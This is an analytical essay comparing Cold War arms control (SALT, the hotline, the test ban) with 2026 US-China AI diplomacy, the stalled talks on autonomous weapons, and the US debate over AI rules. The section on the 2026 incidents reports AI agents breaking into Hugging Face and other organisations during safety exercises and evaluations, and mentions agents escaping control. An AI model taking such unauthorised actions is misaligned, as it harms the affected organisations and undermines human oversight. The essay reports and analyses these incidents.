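Overall parity helps to explain why the two governments were negotiating at all. *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official history from the Department of Defense, describes how the Soviet build-up had turned American superiority into parity by the time of the first SALT agreements. The Soviet Union had rejected a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and accepted limits in 1972, once it had caught up. But parity cannot explain why the two governments limited missile defences and not MIRVs, because it was the same in both negotiations.

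The difference in what satellites could detect mattered more, but mainly after 1970. A missile defence needs large radars that take years to build, so photographs could reveal a violation long before the system worked. Satellites could not see a deployed MIRV because it was inside the missile, but a ban would have been much easier to check while the United States was still testing. The State Department, Smith's agency, Kissinger's own science advisers and an outside advisory committee under John McCloy all thought that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors. The Joint Chiefs disagreed. If the civilians were right, verification did not prevent a ban in 1969. It became a much more serious obstacle as the United States completed its tests.

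SALT II later partly solved this problem by treating every missile of a type that either country had tested with MIRVs as if it carried them, so each side could count launchers instead of warheads. In a White House paper held by the Ford Library, officials ranked possible "MIRV counting rules" by usefulness. In July 1979 Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that briefings had convinced him the United States would detect any militarily significant violation. Counting launchers could support a ceiling on MIRVs, but it could not show whether a particular missile carried one warhead or several.

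Domestic politics constrained missile defences more than multiple warheads. The Senate split evenly over missile defences, and because Congress could refuse to pay for the new bases Safeguard needed, Laird and Packard had to plan for a refusal. The Senate later voted 72 to 6 for a general halt, but that resolution was only advisory and changed policy less. MIRVs also gave the public less to protest about than interceptors and radars near their homes, because the United States could put MIRVs on missiles in existing silos.

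The effects of cost, effectiveness and the American lead are hard to separate. MIRVs were cheap for the firepower they added, they worked, and only the United States had them. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and neither country had an advantage in them that it could use soon. Krepon (2021) argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Nixon and Kissinger had no alternative to limiting missile defences, because the technology was inadequate, Congress was divided and the Pentagon preferred to spend its money on offensive weapons. Soviet leaders also wanted to avoid a costly race in defences. Any of these reasons could have led to the same treaty, and comparing only two technologies cannot show which was decisive.

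MIRVs give some evidence that the American lead mattered. They did not become less effective or more expensive between 1970 and 1974, but the Soviet Union began to catch up, and the United States went from avoiding a limit on them to asking for one. This fits the argument that a leader resists limits until its lead is in danger. Missile defences fit it less well, because Laird and Packard thought the United States was ahead and supported a limit anyway. However, they supported it only while they believed Congress would not let them use their advantage, and they asked for more bases as soon as that seemed to change.

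The official reason for MIRVs, that the United States needed them to get through Soviet defences, is a weaker explanation. The 1972 treaty limited the Soviet Union to 200 interceptors, and a 1974 change cut this to 100, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs by the hundred. A cautious planner could still have wanted them in case the Soviet Union cheated or withdrew from the treaty. But Packard also saw a political advantage in Soviet defences. In July 1970 he told Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviet Union kept a missile defence around its capital.

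After the Cold War, Russia also came to worry about getting through missile defences. In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, a treaty to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Both countries had such missiles by then, and their rivalry had eased. But according to Krepon, Vladimir Putin, who became Russia's president in 2000, made clear that Russia would need to keep these missiles as insurance if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect.

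## Do rivals act only after a crisis?

No single emergency led to the agreements of 1972, and the rivals who reached agreements soon after something went wrong in 1962 and 2026 had already been discussing the subject. Many people expect rival states to accept rules only after a disaster or a near miss, and the best evidence for this view comes from 1962 and 1963. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they had agreed on a direct line between their capitals and a ban on most nuclear tests. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line of their own about ten weeks after AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into a company's computers.

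### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev and President Kennedy could not reach each other quickly. On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter suggesting a way to end the crisis, and American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode it. A second, tougher message arrived before Kennedy had answered the first. On 28 October Khrushchev had Moscow radio broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles, because a diplomatic cable might have arrived too late.

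American and Soviet negotiators signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It carried typed messages instead of speech to reduce the risk of misunderstanding.

The idea of a direct line predated the crisis. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, had campaigned for one since 1960. The United States included fast communication between heads of government in a disarmament plan of April 1962, and the Soviet Union did the same that July. But both plans were for general and complete disarmament, which neither government expected to achieve. The crisis seems to have led the two governments to pursue this minor provision separately. American negotiators proposed the line in December 1962, and the Soviet Union agreed the following April.

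The test ban had a longer history. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. The next month the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, publicly called for a halt to testing, which Bush had suggested in secret two years earlier. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened formal talks on 31 October 1958. They stopped testing during the talks, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Inspection was the main obstacle, because underground explosions could look like small earthquakes and the Soviet Union would not admit as many inspectors as the Americans wanted.

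On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties. One banned all nuclear tests and required inspections, while the other banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both. In July 1963 it accepted a treaty very similar to the second draft, and the three governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

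The text had changed so little that something else must have changed the Soviet answer, and the crisis is an obvious candidate. In his letter to Khrushchev of 28 October, Kennedy named a test ban as a priority, and in December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. But the Americans would not go below seven, so even after the crisis the two sides remained four or five inspections apart, and the talks stalled again.

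Other circumstances had also changed by the summer of 1963. Both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty. The negotiators had given up on banning underground tests, so both countries could keep developing weapons, and each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The crisis probably brought the agreement forward, but it did not produce the idea of a test ban or the treaty's text.

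In the act-or-wait model, a crisis might lead rivals to act because a near miss raises a government's estimate of the danger, which can make acting now better than waiting. A crisis can also reveal what the rival wants. After October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev each had good reason to think that the other feared war, and in an assurance game that belief makes mutual restraint easier.

A crisis can also destroy trust. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a summit in Paris, where Western leaders had hoped to make progress on the test ban. The summit collapsed, and the test-ban talks lost momentum. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 also delayed the missile talks. Rivals have reached agreements without a crisis, including the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, so a crisis is not necessary. The 1963 test ban fits the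 weaker claim that a crisis can speed up a rule already under discussion.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a safety exercise. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, puts the number of agents at nearly 700. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

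Anthropic then said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Governments could respond to these breaches only after learning of them, which in Anthropic's case may have been months later.

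American and Chinese officials discussed AI on 19 and 20 September, during trade consultations in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as candid and constructive. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that his side had proposed a system for alerting each other to AI safety problems, according to the Chinese business news site Caixin (*贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑*, 2026). The two presidents were to consider the proposal at their summit in Washington that week.

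Late on 25 September, the White House published a list of results from the summit that included a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The summit had at first seemed to produce little on AI, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had ended without a formal agreement on the subject.

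On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is domestic and does not restrain Chinese developers. It is also voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty under it.

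| | Soviet Union and United States | China and United States |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier talks or proposals | Test-ban talks from 1958; direct line in both sides' plans by July 1962 | Official talks on AI in May 2024 |
| Crisis or incident | 16–28 October 1962 | 11–13 July 2026 |
| Agreement on a line | 20 June 1963 | Announced 25 September 2026 |
| Delay after the crisis or incident | Nearly eight months | About ten weeks |
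| Limit on the technology | Partial test ban, 5 August 1963 | None by late November 2026 |

The United States and China moved faster on communication than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1963, but they achieved less. American and Soviet negotiators had signed a document with technical annexes, and the line opened ten weeks later. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments committed to creating a channel but had yet to work out how it would operate.

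### What the incident channel lacks

Berkowitz pointed out that nobody outside the talks knew which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

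Chinese negotiators seem to have had similar questions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, listed what remained to be settled in the November dialogue. The two sides had to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and agree on which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report.

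The 1963 hotline had some of the same gaps. Its founding memorandum provided a link "for use in time of emergency" but did not define an emergency. The two governments did not agree on a list of events they would report, such as an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, until September 1971. By that standard, going two months without agreed thresholds is not unusually slow, and even a vaguely defined channel could be useful if an agent from one country got into a power grid in the other.

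But the Soviet and American governments owned the weapons the hotline concerned, and their own officers would normally have been the first to know of an accident. AI incidents start inside companies. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably behind it, and no government could have warned another of something the developer had not yet noticed. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. California already requires large developers to report some incidents, but to the state government.

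A reporting duty would also raise the same trade-off as inspection. A useful alert would have to explain what an agent had done and perhaps how, which could reveal the state of a company's most advanced work. Triolo thought that whether the channel survived would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. A government that feared leaks could keep the channel open but use it only when the other side had already noticed the incident.

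### What the November meetings settled

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

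Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in any military decision made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his view that competition between the two countries would not affect this understanding.

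VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. The leaders put other commitments in writing that week. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) quotes a joint declaration in which Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese account of the bilateral meeting, reports that Xi wants AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.

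The understanding also leaves its main terms undefined. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The White House did publish a narrower but firmer understanding from November 2024, in which President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

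Trump made a second oral commitment on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a surprise, because he had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race and had said at the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details about what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

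The formal dialogue was a separate meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave its date as 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article from 24 November, still described it as due that month. Published accounts do not show whether the officials met on the 27th or settled anything if they did. The month's known results are the two oral commitments.

### Did the incidents produce the agreement?

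The timing suggests that the rivals acted only after a crisis. The American side proposed the alert system about two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public. The system's purpose also matched the problem. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) connected the emergency line to dangers such as agents that escape control. Triolo also thought an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it.

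But American and Chinese officials had been talking about AI long before July 2026. Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The September 2026 exchange, which UDN calls the first AI dialogue between the two countries, was the first only in the new series under Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* credits the May and September summits together with an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, so some of the groundwork for it may predate the incidents.

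The diplomatic calendar could also explain the date. Trump had announced in November 2025 that Xi would make a state visit to the United States in 2026, and both governments had reasons to want results from it, including an extension of their trade truce. They might have announced an AI dialogue in September even without the summer's incidents. The incidents explain the emergency channel better than they explain the dialogue, because an exchange of views on risks and benefits had been on the agenda since 2023.

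The channel also did not require either country to give up a model, a chip or a research programme, so neither stood to lose much ground to the other. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks, and that an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allowed, since China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

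Limits aimed at the rival were easier to adopt. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department imposed binding rules that further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Caixin reported that US trade representative Jamieson Greer said in September that chip controls were not on the agenda for that month's AI talks. Although the summer's incidents may have made the two governments more willing to talk, they did not reduce US opposition to China catching up.

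Internal records could show how much the incidents mattered. If officials drafted the alert system in the spring of 2026, the case would resemble 1963, when a shock sped up a plan that officials already had. If they first proposed the system after 20 July and cited Hugging Face as the reason, the incidents would have played a larger part.

### Rules without a disaster

Several governments adopted domestic AI rules before any of the 2026 incidents. China issued rules on generative AI in 2023, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York enacted laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, in 2025. Governments therefore don't always wait for a serious accident before regulating AI. They may still have been responding to another kind of shock, since they adopted all of these rules after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the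 technology famous.

An analysis of AI and nuclear energy from 2015 to 2025 examined whether public attention might prompt regulation, as disasters are usually thought to. It combined worldwide news coverage, Google search data and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events. For AI, regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 a month afterwards. News coverage of AI was unusually positive during the same period, so alarm in the press is a poor explanation for the increase.

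Search interest seemed more informative than news, since the amount of coverage did not improve predictions of regulation once the analysis included searches. Searches also helped predict how positive later coverage would be, but coverage did not predict searches. This fits a sequence in which people become curious about a product, journalists follow their audience and governments respond to the interest.

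The statistical tests could not establish that attention caused the regulation, since new capabilities, public interest and new laws may simply have risen together. The sample is also small. The monthly rates imply about 14 regulatory events in the nearly eight years before ChatGPT and 37 in the three years after it. These counts depend on what the compiler treats as an event. Some of the later events also began before ChatGPT, such as the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021.

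Even a firm result would be weak evidence about agreements between rivals. A parliament can pass a law because its voters are interested in a technology, but popular interest in the United States gives China no reason to accept a limit. The test ban had public attention from 1954, when fallout from the Pacific test made news around the world, but the Soviet Union and the United States took another nine years to sign a treaty.

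## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons since 2013, longer than the partial test ban took, and still have no treaty. They set out to regulate a military use of AI in advance.

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A drone that a pilot steers remotely is not autonomous. Autonomous weapons do not have to use AI, although AI can make their behaviour harder to predict.

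The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. They do not vote, and a text passes if no party openly objects, according to *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a South Korean campaigner's eyewitness account in OhmyNews. One party can therefore block a proposal that the other 127 support.

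### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a United Nations (UN) investigator of unlawful killings, raised the subject of autonomous weapons in a report to the Human Rights Council. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation tells Goldberg that this was early for an organisation that critics often call reactive. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and informal expert meetings began in 2014. The parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016.

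In 2019 the parties agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that one of them is that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. By then 28 countries wanted to ban the weapons before anyone had them, according to Swissinfo's *Killer robots*. The next Review Conference, in December 2021, produced only a vague statement about considering further measures. In 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

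Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote but cannot bind states on such matters. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025). In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a call for negotiations by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States and Israel also voted against, and China abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

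The experts finished their work on 5 September 2026, agreeing on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. But Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening the text. The final version leaves out the weapons' design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, adds that American and Russian delegates removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

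Delegates also argued over the order of words. The United States, followed by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, successfully pushed to change "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Egypt's delegate objected that a government might then claim to comply just by fitting a safety device to a machine. Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence saying that people must decide what precautions are legally required and carry them out.

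### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On 16 November 2026, the first day of the Review Conference in Geneva, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Russia had raised a similar objection at the parties' annual meeting two years earlier, according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

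Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate one by 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the drafts is unusually detailed.

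By Friday afternoon the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed to understand. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to negotiating and to any mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The parties adopted this weaker version shortly before five.

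The decision gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

### Who wanted binding rules?

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the conference. The table gives the positions of some of the main participants.

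| | Position in 2026 | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil and other supporters | Start negotiating binding rules now | People must control the use of force; separate national interpretations could weaken the law; the technology is moving quickly |
| Russia | No negotiations and no new prohibitions | Existing law applies in full; states must first agree on terms; the weapons could reduce civilian harm |
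| United States | Five years to draft non-binding guidelines | Testing and legal review can apply existing law; the weapons could be more precise |
| Israel | No binding rules | Whether a weapon is lawful depends on its use and on human involvement, not on autonomy alone |
| China | Abstained in October; reportedly open to a protocol in November | Wants rules developed by consensus within the CCW |

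Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at a Russian foreign-ministry academy, gave Kommersant the summary of American and Israeli reasons. American documents support his account of the United States. Its delegation argued in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) that the technology could help armies comply with humanitarian law. The American preference for voluntary rules also predates President Trump's second term. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported that in December 2021, under President Biden, the United States rejected a binding agreement and proposed a code of conduct.

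Reports disagree about whether France and Germany want binding rules. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) listed them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for such rules. After the conference, Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, placed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which preferred a non-binding agreement. France had been promoting a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, so reporters could reasonably have put it in either group.

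### From anticipatory to reactive

The talks have lasted long enough for the weapons to move along the scale from idea to use.

| Date | State of the talks | State of the weapons | A ban adopted then would have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–19 | First discussions, then guiding principles | Many partly autonomous systems; no generally accepted example of a fully autonomous one | Anticipatory |
| 2021 | Review Conference fails to start negotiations | Possible first attack, in Libya; prototypes in some conflicts | Probably reactive, but before regular deployment |
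| 2026 | Experts receive two more years | Reports of deployment in Ukraine and of limited use elsewhere | Reactive, but before widespread deployment |

In March 2019 Swissinfo stated that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although twelve countries had reportedly deployed or begun developing more than 380 partly autonomous military systems. Two years later, according to HotNews' *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași*, a UN panel reported that the first attack by autonomous drones might already have happened in Libya.

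The evidence from Ukraine is harder to interpret because sources differ on how autonomous the weapons there are. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons there, and the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls such weapons "already a reality". But KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous and still remotely controlled by people. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one, but that manufacturers expect a person to keep deciding whether to strike. Activists cited in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say drones that choose their own targets have appeared in a few conflict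 zones but are not yet widespread.

These accounts can all be true of different drones. Public information often doesn't show whether a person approved a particular attack, so the date of the first autonomous strike is uncertain. The date also depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. In Data News' *Ontwapeningsdeskundigen buigen zich over 'killer robots'*, Michael Biontino, formerly Germany's expert at the talks, said that Patriot air-defence missiles do not count, because they fire automatically only at targets that people have programmed in advance. He saw a large grey zone between automatic and autonomous weapons. A definition that included such air defences would make the whole effort to regulate autonomous weapons reactive, since armies had deployed such systems decades before 2013.

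Better evidence that the weapons existed did not persuade the main opponents of a treaty. In September 2020 the American delegation's *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) asked for discussion "grounded in reality rather than speculative scenarios". By November 2026 Brazil's chief delegate told the conference that these were no longer weapons of the future. But in September of that year, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it had still seen no convincing argument for "preventive" restrictions.

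### Does the consensus rule explain the failure?

Russia was able to block the negotiating mandate in November because the convention's parties decide by consensus, but that rule does not explain why Russia wanted to block it or why the supporters have not negotiated elsewhere. Under Article 8 of the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots, a majority of the parties can call a negotiating conference. That would take 65 parties, and 70 had endorsed negotiations by September. The conference might not be able to adopt a protocol over Russian and American objections, but states could also negotiate through the General Assembly, or on their own as they did over landmines.

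Supporters may be reluctant to leave the CCW because they want the military powers in the treaty. Like the landmine ban, a treaty on autonomous weapons could exist without the United States, Russia and China, but it would do little to limit the competition among them.

### Definitions and existing law

Disagreement over definitions has slowed the talks. The United States long held that the experts did not need a working definition, because humanitarian law applies to every weapon. It later acknowledged that states were reaching different conclusions about what to do because they disagreed about the weapons' characteristics. Kozyulin says that Russia also fears a ban might cover highly automated systems already in service.

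The experts agreed on a description of autonomous weapons by consensus in September 2026, but two months later Russia still refused to negotiate. States could have settled the remaining disputes during negotiations, as they usually do. Some arguments over wording were really about how much to restrict. Pakistan, for example, wanted the description to refer to a "group of specific targets" instead of a "specific group of targets". It feared that the second wording would leave out a machine that chose its own targets from a general profile, such as people carrying weapons.

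Russia's claim that existing law is enough is partly right. Commanders must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. The ICRC objects that they may be unable to do so with a weapon whose effects they cannot predict or limit. If opponents objected only to new obligations, they should have been willing to negotiate a protocol that restated the old ones. Drafts in the final week moved towards this by emphasising the clarification of existing law, but Russia rejected those too. It may have feared that negotiations would go beyond the mandate, so its refusal does not prove that its legal argument was insincere.

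### Rivalry and the comparison with blinding lasers

Autonomous weapons could be very useful. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reports that military planners hope these weapons will keep soldiers out of danger and make decisions faster than people can. A state that gave them up alone could fall far behind its rivals. Cheating on a treaty would also be hard to detect, because a software change could let a drone attack without a human decision, and the drone would look the same as before. American satellites similarly had trouble detecting multiple warheads inside a missile.

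The most determined opponents, Russia, the United States and Israel, all invest heavily in autonomous weapons, which fits this explanation. But their stated reasons were legal and humanitarian, so the evidence that they feared a rival is indirect. Rivalry also doesn't determine every state's position. The Guardian reported that Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and China supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. This is weak evidence of what they would sign, since a government can safely endorse a treaty it expects another state to block.

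States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers under the same convention and by consensus, although humanitarian law already applied to lasers, prototypes existed and the United States had at first opposed a ban. So neither the consensus rule, nor existing general law, nor the first weapons are enough to prevent an agreement.

Blinding lasers offered less military advantage than autonomous weapons, and states banned them when rivalry was milder. That ban was also much narrower, since engineers could add autonomy to many kinds of weapon. A broader ban would require each state to give up more, so this one comparison cannot show how much of the resistance comes from rivalry and how much from the scope of the proposals.

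A narrower proposal would be a better test of why there is no treaty. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and only to restrict the rest. If the United States and Russia accepted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, while keeping those that attack missiles or tanks, the breadth of wider bans would look like the main obstacle. As of August 2026, the experts had not addressed weapons that target people, according to Stop Killer Robots.

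## How has fear of China affected the timing of American AI rules?

American politicians openly name China when they argue over domestic AI law, whereas the governments that opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons gave legal and humanitarian reasons and seldom named a rival. President Trump named China in an interview that the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast on 8 November 2026. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) notes that his party had lost both the House and the Senate five days earlier. According to Business Standard's *Trump says he threatened AI executive with arrest over security concerns*, he said "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want to put the country in "a deep second position" because "if we don't have it, China's gonna have it".

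When Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes him and argues at length against this view.

The argument for waiting combines four claims:

- rules slow American developers;
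- China will not slow down too;
- the American lead is small enough for the delay to matter;
- keeping the lead is worth the risk of going without rules.

In the act-or-wait model, the first three claims together imply that the rival loss, L, is large. The fourth claim is that L outweighs the harm a rule would prevent. If any of the first three is wrong, L is small, and the case for waiting has to rest on the rule's drawbacks at home.

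### Do rules slow American developers?

The bills that American legislators have fought over most recently would do little to delay research. Utah's HB 286, a typical example, would have applied to developers of the largest models and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) lists its main requirements. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers they mistreated could have sued them. A company can do most of this while it trains its next model. A law that made developers wait for a licence before training would delay them far more, and Cruz's remark does not distinguish between these two kinds of law.

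Companies have objected even to lighter rules. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI argued that state laws could burden developers, weaken American competitiveness and undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead.

Abiri replies that well-designed rules can speed up an industry. After Congress introduced fees and deadlines for drug reviews in 1992, the Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent by setting up a "sandbox" in which firms could test products under supervision. IBM reported that adopting common standards for tracking data cut the time it spent clearing outside data by 58 per cent.

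These examples show that a good approval process works better than a bad one, but not that approval is faster than no approval, which is the alternative American AI developers have in mind. IBM chose its own standards, so its experience is weak evidence about the effect of a law. Abiri also reports that firms that finished testing in the British sandbox attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but stronger firms were probably more likely to get in and to finish.

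He concedes that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. AI bills that exempt small developers avoid the worst of this problem. On the available evidence, the first claim is probably wrong about reporting and disclosure but right about licences and compulsory pauses.

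### Will China carry on regardless?

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Trump was therefore wrong when he told CBS that China "has no guardrails", though he then added that it has whatever guardrails President Xi decides on.

China could have its own rules and still decline to match American ones. In *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (Kelly and Feng, 2026), Emily Feng, a White House correspondent for the American broadcaster NPR, describes the fear among Trump's advisers that China would promise restraint, break the promise and use the time to overtake the United States. Feng questions whether China is trying to build the most powerful models first. Its planning documents emphasise putting AI to use quickly, and its leaders have no interest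 in a system that could destroy everybody. Other Chinese statements sound more competitive. In 2018 Xi told senior officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

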